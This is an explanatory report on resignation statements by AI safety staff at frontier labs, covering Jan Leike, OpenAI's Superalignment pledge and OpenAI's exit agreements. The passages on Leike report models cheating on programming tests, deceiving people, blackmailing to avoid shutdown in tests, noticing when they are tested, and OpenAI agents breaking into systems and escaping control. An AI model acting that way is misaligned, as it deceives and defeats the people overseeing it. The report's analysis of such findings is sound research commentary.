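# Resignation statements by AI safety staff at frontier labs, 2024–2026

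## What the statements are and the kinds of claim they make

Since 2024, researchers and policy staff have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and publicly explained why. All three are frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the people who spoke had worked on safety. Some complained about their employer's conduct, including its promises, spending and choice of customers. Others made claims about AI itself, for example that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. Many did both in the same letter, and press coverage tends to conflate the two.

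A few terms come up in nearly every statement. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Speakers set the threshold differently, so two people who both call a lab unprepared for AGI may mean different systems. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The unchecked case is the hard part, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently outside it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then continue that research.

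### Safety staff and why their exits get attention

"Safety" covers several jobs at a frontier lab. Alignment researchers study why models go wrong and look for training methods that prevent it. Before a release, testers measure a model's dangerous capabilities, such as its ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards teams build the defences around a finished model, and policy staff draft the company's rules and deal with governments.

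In practice people move between these. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that he had studied sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users), built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes the letter at length. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports, known as system cards, for 12 launches of frontier models.

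Capabilities staff work to make the models more capable. Some work on pretraining, the long and expensive first phase in which a model acquires its general knowledge. Others work on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

Few people who leave technology companies make the news, but safety staff do, partly because they have seen test results and internal arguments that outsiders cannot check, and partly because of what their leaving might indicate. When two researchers quit in the same week of February 2026, Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* treated the exits as a reason to ask whether commercial pressure had begun to outweigh safety commitments. The labs also have a practical reason to care. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin argues that companies fear their own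 staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

A resignation can also draw wide public attention. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of attention to AI risk after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. They add that chief executives of frontier labs called for a slowdown in the same few days, so it is hard to say how much of the surge his resignation caused. By October, resignation statements were familiar enough that Robinson opened his own essay by calling the form "something of a cliché". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reproduces the line.

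Quitting a well-paid job is decent evidence that people believe what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right. How far to trust their claims depends a good deal on what they were in a position to know.

### Who counts

In this report, a resignation statement is a public explanation by someone who chose to leave. This excludes dismissals, which journalists often mix in with resignations. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov among researchers who "are walking away" from the labs, though OpenAI fired both over alleged leaks. In 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the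 firings. The three dispute this. Researchers who were fired may have important things to say about safety, but they did not choose to leave, and the dispute over the firing casts doubt on both sides' accounts.

Departures without a stated reason also need separate treatment. The person may have a grievance, a better offer or an exit contract that forbids criticism, and outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

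The last distinction is between safety staff and capabilities staff. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* places Coxon in a string of resignations by "safety-focused researchers", yet the same article gives his speciality as pretraining. Shaya Zarkesh, who also left Anthropic in 2026, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he worked on reinforcement learning and then ran a research infrastructure team. Neither man's job was to make models safe. This does not discredit them, but someone who trains models has a good view of how fast they improve and a poorer one of where alignment research stands. The reverse is more or less true of an alignment researcher.

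### Five kinds of claim

Almost everything in the statements falls under one of these headings, or a mixture of them:

- A culture claim is about how carefully a company works and what it rewards.
- A resource claim is that safety work lacks computing power, staff, time or the freedom to publish.
- A leadership claim is about whether leaders keep their promises, deserve trust or have chosen the right strategy.
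- A technical claim is about what researchers know, or do not know, about making AI systems safe, and how fast that knowledge grows.
- A pace claim is about how soon, or how fast, more dangerous AI capabilities will arrive.

A statement is a claim about the technology, rather than a complaint about the company, if it would still be true were the company to have trustworthy leaders and unlimited safety funding. Such claims are either technical claims or pace claims.

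These invented sentences show how the test works. "My team could not get enough chips to run its experiments" is a resource claim, because unlimited funding would make it false at once. "Nobody can tell from a model's behaviour in tests how it will behave when it runs a hospital's computers" is a technical claim, because new executives would not make it false, and a larger budget would not do so immediately. "Within three years AI systems will do most AI research" is a pace claim. Those changes would not make it false either, because rival labs would carry on whatever happened at the researcher's lab.

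The fourth sentence is closer to what people actually write: "We keep releasing models we don't understand because management is afraid of falling behind." It makes two claims, and the test has to be applied to each separately. The staff's lack of understanding is a technical claim, because it would still be true under better managers. The claim that management releases the models anyway, out of fear of competitors, is about leadership, since it would be false of a company with better managers. A reader can accept either claim without the other, and they call for different evidence. Published research on how models work bears on the technical claim, while the leadership claim needs memos, minutes or the word of people who were in the room.

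The test needs a slightly generous reading in two places. "Trustworthy" has to include sound judgement and some attention to the company's habits as well as honesty. Otherwise, a complaint that engineers treat launch dates as immovable, or that an honest chief executive has picked a bad strategy, would count as a claim about the technology. The imagined change also has to happen on the day of the statement, because over ten years unlimited funding might well buy the missing knowledge, and then hardly any claim would count as technical.

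Some of the complaints would still stand even if alignment were solved. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, and Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a military contract, as he recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. An AI system that did exactly what its developers and users intended could still sell things to lonely people or choose targets for an army.

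### Not solved, not ready, not on track

Three sentences about alignment sound alike and mean different things.

"Alignment is not solved" is a technical claim about the present. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, made a claim of this type in September 2026 while still employed there. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The statement gives no timeline, so someone could agree with it and still expect a solution in time.

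"We are not ready" is incomplete unless the speaker says what for. A lab might be ready for next year's model and far from ready for superintelligence. Readiness also requires more than alignment. A company with a perfect alignment method would still be unready if thieves could copy its models, if its staff ignored the method under deadline pressure, or if no government had the power to step in. Money or better management would close some of these gaps but not others, so the speaker could be making any of the five kinds of claim. The speaker may also think the danger is still far off.

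"We are not on track" compares the date when researchers will have alignment methods good enough for a truly dangerous system with the date when such a system will exist. Alignment is unsolved until the methods exist, but the field is on track if they arrive no later than the system. If the methods are 10 years away and the system is 20 years away, alignment is unsolved and the field is on track. If the system is instead 5 years away, the field is off track, even though knowledge of alignment is the same. Nobody knows either date, so in practice a speaker who calls the field off track means that the chance of the system arriving before the methods is too high to accept.

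The claim therefore needs both a technical half (S is large) and a pace half (C is small), and a critic can attack either one. Two researchers may agree about every result in the alignment literature and still disagree about whether the field is on track, because one expects dangerous systems in three years and the other in thirty. Recursive self-improvement could shrink both numbers, because automated research would bring dangerous systems closer and might also speed up alignment work. Whether alignment work would keep up is a separate technical question.

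A company can also increase S by giving its safety team too little computing power, or increase C by slowing the training of new models. So a resource claim or a leadership claim can help explain why a field is off track. It cannot show that it is, because how well a lab is run does not by itself determine how much time it has.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made two of these claims in his reply to Coxon. According to Nolan, he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Having no plan is a stronger admission than having no solution, because a lab can know how to reach an answer years before it gets there. "Not clearly on track" is weaker than "off track" because Anthropic might still find a plan in time, so summarizing it as "Anthropic is off track" would overstate what he wrote.

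### The main statements by date

People may explain their departure months after they leave. William Saunders had already left OpenAI when Fortune (2024) counted the company's departures that May, but he made his best-known remarks later in the year. Turner's last day was 9 June 2026, and his essay appeared in July.

Reports also give different dates for some of the statements. Nolan puts Coxon's post on a Monday, Fortune (2026) on Tuesday 8 September, and Hiscott and Hendrycks on 9 September. The later two dates are consistent if he posted late on Tuesday, American time. Scripps News dates Hitzig's essay to a Tuesday, but Tech Brew (2026) and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) date it to Wednesday, which was 11 February. The table follows the majority in each case.

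| Name | Lab | Job | Date of statement | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Forum comments, then press interviews |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Head of alignment | 17 May 2024 | Posts on X |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | Safety researcher | Later in 2024 (left early that year) | Interviews and Senate testimony |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | October 2024 | Essay on Substack |
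| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Safety researcher | Late 2024 | Message on Substack |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | Safety researcher | January 2025 | Posts on X |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head of safeguards research | 9 February 2026 | Letter on X |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Research scientist | 11 February 2026 | Guest essay in The New York Times |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Research scientist, alignment | July 2026 (left 9 June) | Essay in Transformer, an online publication |
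| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Pretraining researcher (capabilities staff) | 8 September 2026 | Post on X |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | Lead writer of safety reports | 3 October 2026 | Essay in The Atlantic |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | Research infrastructure lead (capabilities staff) | 26 November 2026 (left about three months earlier) | Open letter on his own website |

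## Jan Leike and the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024

Outsiders can check part of Jan Leike's resignation statement against a public promise OpenAI had made about his team's work ten months earlier. What he published after moving to a competitor also helps show which of his complaints were about OpenAI and which were about the state of alignment research.

### What OpenAI set up in July 2023

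On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike, who was already head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that OpenAI had no solution for steering or controlling it.

The usual alignment method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, so Leike and Sutskever expected it to fail with systems much smarter than their supervisors. They added in a footnote that other assumptions might also fail. For example, a model might stop generalizing well once in use, or learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

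The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system able to do the team's own job, so that people would not have to align a superintelligence themselves. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step. In the introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from later that month, the host summed up the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

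Most of the difficulty lay in making the automated researcher trustworthy, and much of the team's agenda addressed that problem. To train the researcher on work that people find hard to judge, the team planned to have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, a method known as scalable oversight. It also planned to study how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. To check the resulting model, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods caught them.

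OpenAI gave the team four years, until July 2027, to solve the "core technical challenges". Leike and Sutskever used "solve" to mean producing evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not promise success, but they were optimistic and described alignment as a tractable machine learning problem.

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Compute is the industry's word for computing power, mostly from specialized chips. Leike was pleased with the figure and wrote in a post that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

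But the wording left OpenAI room to give the team less than a fifth of its computing power. The 20% applied to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips acquired later did not count. If the company's computing power grew fivefold, a fifth of the old amount would be 4% of the new total. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not strictly to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It set no schedule for providing the compute within the four years.

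### The departures

The team lasted a little over ten months. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and he wrote a friendly post expressing confidence in the company. Leike explained his own resignation on X on Friday 17 May. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, reports that the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere. Some members, including William Saunders, had already left.

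Sutskever had in practice been absent for half a year. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever gave up his board seat and never came back to work. Some press reports said he was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work after that November and played no part in directing it.

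In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of computing power delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Leike's thread, claim by claim

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. This is a claim about leadership, specifically about strategy. He did not accuse anyone of lying, and he did not mention the 20% pledge, which Kahn's reporting added to the story four days later.

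He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which made the research harder and harder to do. This was a fairly modest claim about resources, since he described the shortage as occasional and recent and gave no figures.

Headlines picked up Leike's claim that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported it the same day. The claim is mainly about culture, but it is also partly about leadership, since executives decide what to launch and when. Leike said the decline had gone on for years, so by his account it began before the November crisis. This claim is the hardest of his to check because he gave no example of a process that OpenAI had skipped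 or a launch that it should have delayed.

Two of Leike's remarks would have applied whoever ran OpenAI. He wrote that building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous, and that people urgently need to work out how to steer and control such machines. The second remark implies a technical claim, that people do not yet know how to do this, and "urgently" adds a claim about pace. Neither remark was in dispute between Leike and the company, which had published much the same thing under his name ten months earlier.

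Leike argued that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects of AI on society. He added that these problems are hard to get right and that he was concerned OpenAI was not on a trajectory to get there. Of everything in his statement, the sentence about trajectory sounds most like a verdict on alignment itself, but it refers to all of these problems.

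Leike's stated concern was how OpenAI divided its effort, which trustworthy leaders and unlimited safety funding would have resolved. He warned that OpenAI would not be ready if it carried on this way. He did not say that alignment cannot be solved or that the field as a whole was off track. His list also covered issues other than alignment.

The sentence still has some technical content. Neglect would matter much less if the problems were easy, and Leike did not claim that more money and staff would be enough to solve them. He may well have privately doubted that they would be. But anyone who quotes the thread as evidence that a leading expert had given up on alignment is reading in something he did not write, and what he did next suggests he had not given up.

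### Whether OpenAI kept the 20% pledge

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its computing power came through the ordinary budget that the company reviews every quarter.

OpenAI researchers can also ask for extra capacity between those reviews, which the company calls "flex" compute. Leadership routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests, according to the sources. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI replied to Kahn.

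One source conceded that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule.

This defence is weak, however. OpenAI never told the team about any such schedule, and in May 2024 it disbanded the main group the compute was for. The company would have to argue that the compute was due later and would go to other teams, which it could have told Kahn but did not.

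The refused requests are stronger evidence than the missing 20%, because they do not depend on how anyone reads the pledge. But Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs and some because they feared losing equity they had already earned. Kahn also does not say how much computing power the team requested or received, or how often other teams were refused. Refusals may have been common if the whole company was short of chips. Even then, OpenAI had publicly promised computing power for this work, a promise most projects did not have, so the refusals still reflect a choice by its leaders.

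The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five backed Leike's account, saying that access got worse after the November crisis and that the team had lost, in Sutskever, the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share. If so, the safety budget depended on his political position and suffered when he lost a fight with the chief executive. Another source said that the shortage had been there from the start, which would mean that the pledge never had a real budget behind it, even while Sutskever was in favour. Leike's phrase "over the past few months" fits the majority's account better.

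Either way, Kahn's reporting supports the claim about resources in Leike's thread and suggests that Leike understated the problem. It has little bearing on whether OpenAI's culture had declined over several years, which Kahn did not set out to examine.

### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him for everything he had done and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn summarized their approach as putting much more weight on testing the models now in development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. They said this approach would need "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing", careful thought at every step, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

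The parts of the reply that Kahn quotes don't address computing power or the pledge, so they don't answer the claim about resources. As a response to the disagreement over priorities, the reply deserves more attention, because Altman and Brockman were defending a substantive position. Mistakes are easier to notice in ideas that researchers can test on existing models than in ideas about systems nobody has built. But Leike and Sutskever had argued in 2023 that researchers could study many of the problems empirically using the models of the time. Their team's main paper was a set of experiments, so the contrast between testing and theory doesn't describe the team's work well.

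The founding announcement also contains the best objection to the Altman and Brockman approach. A feedback loop works only if someone can tell when a model has gone wrong. If systems become so capable that people cannot follow what they are doing, the loop will fail when mistakes are most harmful. OpenAI had created the Superalignment team to prepare for that situation, and a lab that learns mainly from its current models may be poorly prepared for it.

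### Leike at Anthropic

On 28 May 2024, 11 days after his thread, Leike announced in a post quoted in *The Breaking Point* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on scalable oversight, automated alignment research and weak-to-strong generalization, the field's name for the weak-supervisor experiments of December 2023. This was more or less the research programme that OpenAI had just broken up. Leike had been publicly hopeful about alignment for years, and Longterm Wiki has a copy of his December 2022 post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The new job alone would not show that he was hopeful, since someone who thought the problem hopeless might still take it on the grounds that a small chance is better than none.

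Leike has since become more hopeful. In January 2026 he published an essay on his Substack, *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that it increasingly looks solvable. "This is the most optimistic I've been about alignment," he wrote.

Leike's optimism had dipped before then. Labs were training their models with more and more reinforcement learning, and an old worry was that this would produce systems that deceive people in pursuit of their own goals. Early results looked bad. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 and o3 deceived people at high rates, and most such models resorted to blackmail in tests where it could keep them from being shut down. In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well".

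What changed his mind was mainly a measurement that he calls automated auditing. It uses three models:

- An auditing model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to draw the model under test into bad behaviour.
- The model under test responds, often over many steps.
- A judge model reads the record and scores how misaligned the behaviour was.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released that May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available, and says that other tests and users' impressions are consistent with it.

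An obvious objection is that a model may behave well because it notices it is being tested. Leike's team looked for this by examining the models' internals. In Opus 4.5's case, they found and removed training data that was making the model more aware of tests, and the finished model was both less aware of them and less misaligned. He concludes that the effect is real but small compared with the overall progress. This is decent evidence about one company's models, and he says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

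Leike was also struck by how little it took to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, when they act as agents. His colleagues added some example data, some reinforcement learning prompts and some artificial data for the system that assigns rewards. The rate of such actions on their tests fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike notes in a footnote that if behaviour is that easy to change, someone could also make an evil version of Claude quite easily.

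His other reason for hope is that the 2023 plan looks closer to working. He says that by the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, running standard experiments mostly without help, and reading most of the transcripts that researchers used to read themselves. Around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff rather than lose their AI tools. In April 2026 Anthropic published a research post titled *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which the newsletter digest Fred Talks (2026) reposted.

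### How much of the 2024 warning was about OpenAI

Leike's position on superintelligence has hardly changed. He writes that researchers still do alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce. He says that the problem of aligning systems whose actions people can no longer follow remains unsolved. His team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for tasks with no clear right answer, such as judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing, and made little progress. He also thinks that recursive self-improvement has begun and may leave little time.

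Leike's 2024 thread criticized OpenAI's trajectory, but its technical claim was about the whole field, and he stands by it. At Anthropic, he continued working on the same unsolved problem with the same plan and became more hopeful. He attributes that hope to experimental results that nobody had in May 2024, not to Anthropic having better priorities. By his account, the results extend to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 he rates as about level with Opus 4.5 on automated auditing.

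If the thread is read as a prediction that OpenAI's models would soon behave worse than its competitors', that comparison counts against it. It counts less against what Leike wrote, because he was worried about preparation for later, more capable systems. It also gives some support to Altman and Brockman, because much of the progress Leike reports came from testing and correcting current models. Leike is partly describing the record of his current employer, Anthropic, and his main evidence comes from a test that Anthropic uses to guide its own training, which is a reason to want outside confirmation.

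The remaining dispute is whether the automated researcher can do the hard part. Leike still holds to the 2023 plan, in which people only have to build a researcher they can trust. He argues that they could check its work because it is in their own field, and that a human-level system could find the solution if human researchers could.

A reader commenting under the essay criticises the checking step, arguing that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. The reader adds that researchers make small judgements in everything they do, down to which results to plot, so there is no separate "judgement" component to inspect. Leike's proposed remedies include having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which would catch random errors but do much less about errors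 that all the copies share.

Leike's Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger agrees with him that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but is more pessimistic about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), writes that he is still "very worried" about the future. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt shares Leike's view that the outcome depends heavily on effort, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* groups the two together. Greenblatt thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

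Events since January 2026 have made the essay's good news look less certain. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and into OpenAI's own systems. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) describes later reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control on other occasions. These incidents provide little evidence about Anthropic's models, but they weaken the idea that labs in general had learned to manage misalignment as they scaled up training.

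Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, drew a much darker conclusion in a series of lectures published after the attack in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. Leike looked at the same kind of correction in 2025 and saw the bad behaviour almost disappear from his tests. If Christiano is right, some of it may have shifted to situations his tests do not cover.

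## Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, a few weeks before Jan Leike, and at first said very little in public. His resignation is known as much for his refusal to sign an exit agreement as for his reasons for leaving. The refusal helped reveal that OpenAI had for years made departing employees promise never to criticise it. After that, the silence of earlier leavers was no longer a reliable sign that they were content.

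### Why Kokotajlo left

Kokotajlo gave up a philosophy PhD to work at two research groups, AI Impacts and then the Center on Long-Term Risk, before he joined OpenAI. There he forecast AI progress and researched governance, meaning the rules and institutions that companies and governments need for advanced AI. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* places him on the company's governance team.

In *Daniel Kokotajlo*, his profile page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, he writes that he quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". This is a claim about both OpenAI's leaders and how soon AGI will arrive. If AGI were 50 years away, the character of the company's leaders in 2024 would hardly matter, because others would be in charge by then. Kokotajlo thought it was much nearer. That August, he told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was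 "fairly close" to AGI and not ready to handle "all that entails". A critic who agreed with him about only the leaders or only the timeline would have much less reason to resign.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI hoping that it would behave more responsibly as AGI approached, but he gradually lost trust in it. He told Fortune that his worries about its culture began before the boardroom crisis of November 2023. Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats in that crisis, which more or less ended his trust in the company. By June 2024 he was telling The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there", a remark that Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reproduces.

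Kokotajlo also told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This claim is easier to check than a judgment of someone's character, because drafts and emails would show what OpenAI had held back or softened. The company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

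Kokotajlo made his clearest remark about alignment itself in a phone call with Joshua Rothman, who described it in The New Yorker in 2025. Kokotajlo said that advances in alignment were lagging behind gains in intelligence and that researchers were hurtling toward powerful systems they couldn't control, which implies that the whole field is off track. He made a related point in TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, where he said that a "sane civilization" would wait until it had a better idea of how to keep the technology safe, a view that doesn't depend on AGI being near.

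Kokotajlo made both remarks as a forecaster who followed alignment research. Leike, who led that research, was more hopeful. Kokotajlo's resignation is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's leaders, whom he had watched at work, than about the prospects for alignment.

### What OpenAI asked its leavers to sign

Kokotajlo explained his position in a LessWrong thread where the user simeon_c asked whether funders should compensate him. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still bound him, but he took on no new obligations when he left. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

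Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth, or more. When another user asked what he meant, he said it was like a family with $15 giving up a further $85, rather than a family with $100 giving up $85 of it. By that estimate, the equity was worth between five and six times everything else the family owned.

Some people in the thread at first assumed he meant unvested equity, which employees normally lose when they quit. Vested equity consists of shares, or share-like units, that an employee has already earned, and companies rarely touch it. On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's thread, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that vested equity was exactly what OpenAI had threatened. Her second story, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. According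 to the two stories, the process worked like this:

1. OpenAI granted equity through a holding company. Under that company's incorporation documents, which Altman signed on 10 April 2023, a leaver's vested equity would vanish unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A release is normally a promise not to sue.
2. The leaver received a separation letter repeating the condition. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the letter.
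3. The agreement itself went far beyond a promise not to sue. It contained a non-disparagement clause, under which the leaver could never criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life, and a secrecy clause, under which they could not even admit that the agreement existed. In return, they kept equity they had already earned.
4. In two cases that Piper reviewed, OpenAI allowed only seven days to sign. When one leaver asked for another week to consult a lawyer, a company representative insisted on the deadline. A second leaver, who asked for two more weeks, got the reply that refusing "could impact your equity".
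5. One man refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed the threat and told him that without a signature he could not take part in future tender offers, which are sales that a private company organises so that staff can turn their shares into cash.

The last threat could work even if OpenAI cancelled nothing, because equity is worth little to an owner who can't sell it. Most departing employees complied. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

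The secrecy clause made the rest of the agreement much harder to notice. A former employee under an ordinary gag clause can tell a journalist that a contract prevents them from answering. Former OpenAI employees would have broken their agreement by saying even that. In the thread about Kokotajlo, one user defended ordinary confidentiality agreements as normal and fairly harmless, but thought that anyone who signs a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably stay out of roles where people might take their silence about a company as a good sign.

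The contract may not have been valid. *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) relays a lawyer's argument that a contract requires each side to give something, and OpenAI offered only not to take away what the departing employee already had. This argument might well have succeeded in court, but few people would risk millions of dollars on an untested argument, particularly with only a week to find a lawyer.

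### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

After Piper's first story appeared, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said he had not known about it. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

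OpenAI may well never have taken back anyone's equity, but that is only modestly reassuring, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat when nearly everyone gives in to it.

Altman's signature on the incorporation documents makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept, but it doesn't prove that he knew about the terms, because chief executives do sign papers they haven't read closely. Mowshowitz argues that lawyers would not add such an unusual clause without asking. He adds that OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February 2024, yet Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, was still signing documents with these terms on 29 April. One defence of Altman is that he is too shrewd to have knowingly approved terms that were bound to come out. Mowshowitz replies that they had stayed secret for years and might still be secret if Kokotajlo had signed.

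On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo, seen by CNBC, promising not to cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. The company also dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the old clauses, except where the promise had been mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees. Kokotajlo, who had never signed, therefore kept the equity he thought he had given up.

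Mowshowitz pointed out two gaps in the release. OpenAI had stated an intention not to enforce the clauses, which is weaker than a new contract, and the memo did not mention tender offers. OpenAI did tell Piper that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it expected this to continue. That statement addresses concerns about people who join competitors, but not about people who criticise OpenAI or refuse to sign.

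Because so few people publicly confirmed their release from the non-disparagement clause, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who were free of it post a statement saying so. Readers could then draw their own conclusions about those who didn't. The method depends on people bothering to post, so a missing statement is weak evidence about any one person.

The affair supports Kokotajlo's claim about OpenAI's leadership. He worried about how the company would behave when outsiders depended on insiders for warnings, and the exit agreements had been suppressing warnings of that kind. The affair does not prove his claim, because a company can treat departing employees badly over money and still handle a dangerous model with care.

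### Gretchen Krueger's complaint

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, resigned on 14 May 2024, a few hours before the news of Leike's and Ilya Sutskever's departures. She explained her decision on X the following week, and Mowshowitz credits OpenAI's policy change with freeing her to do so.

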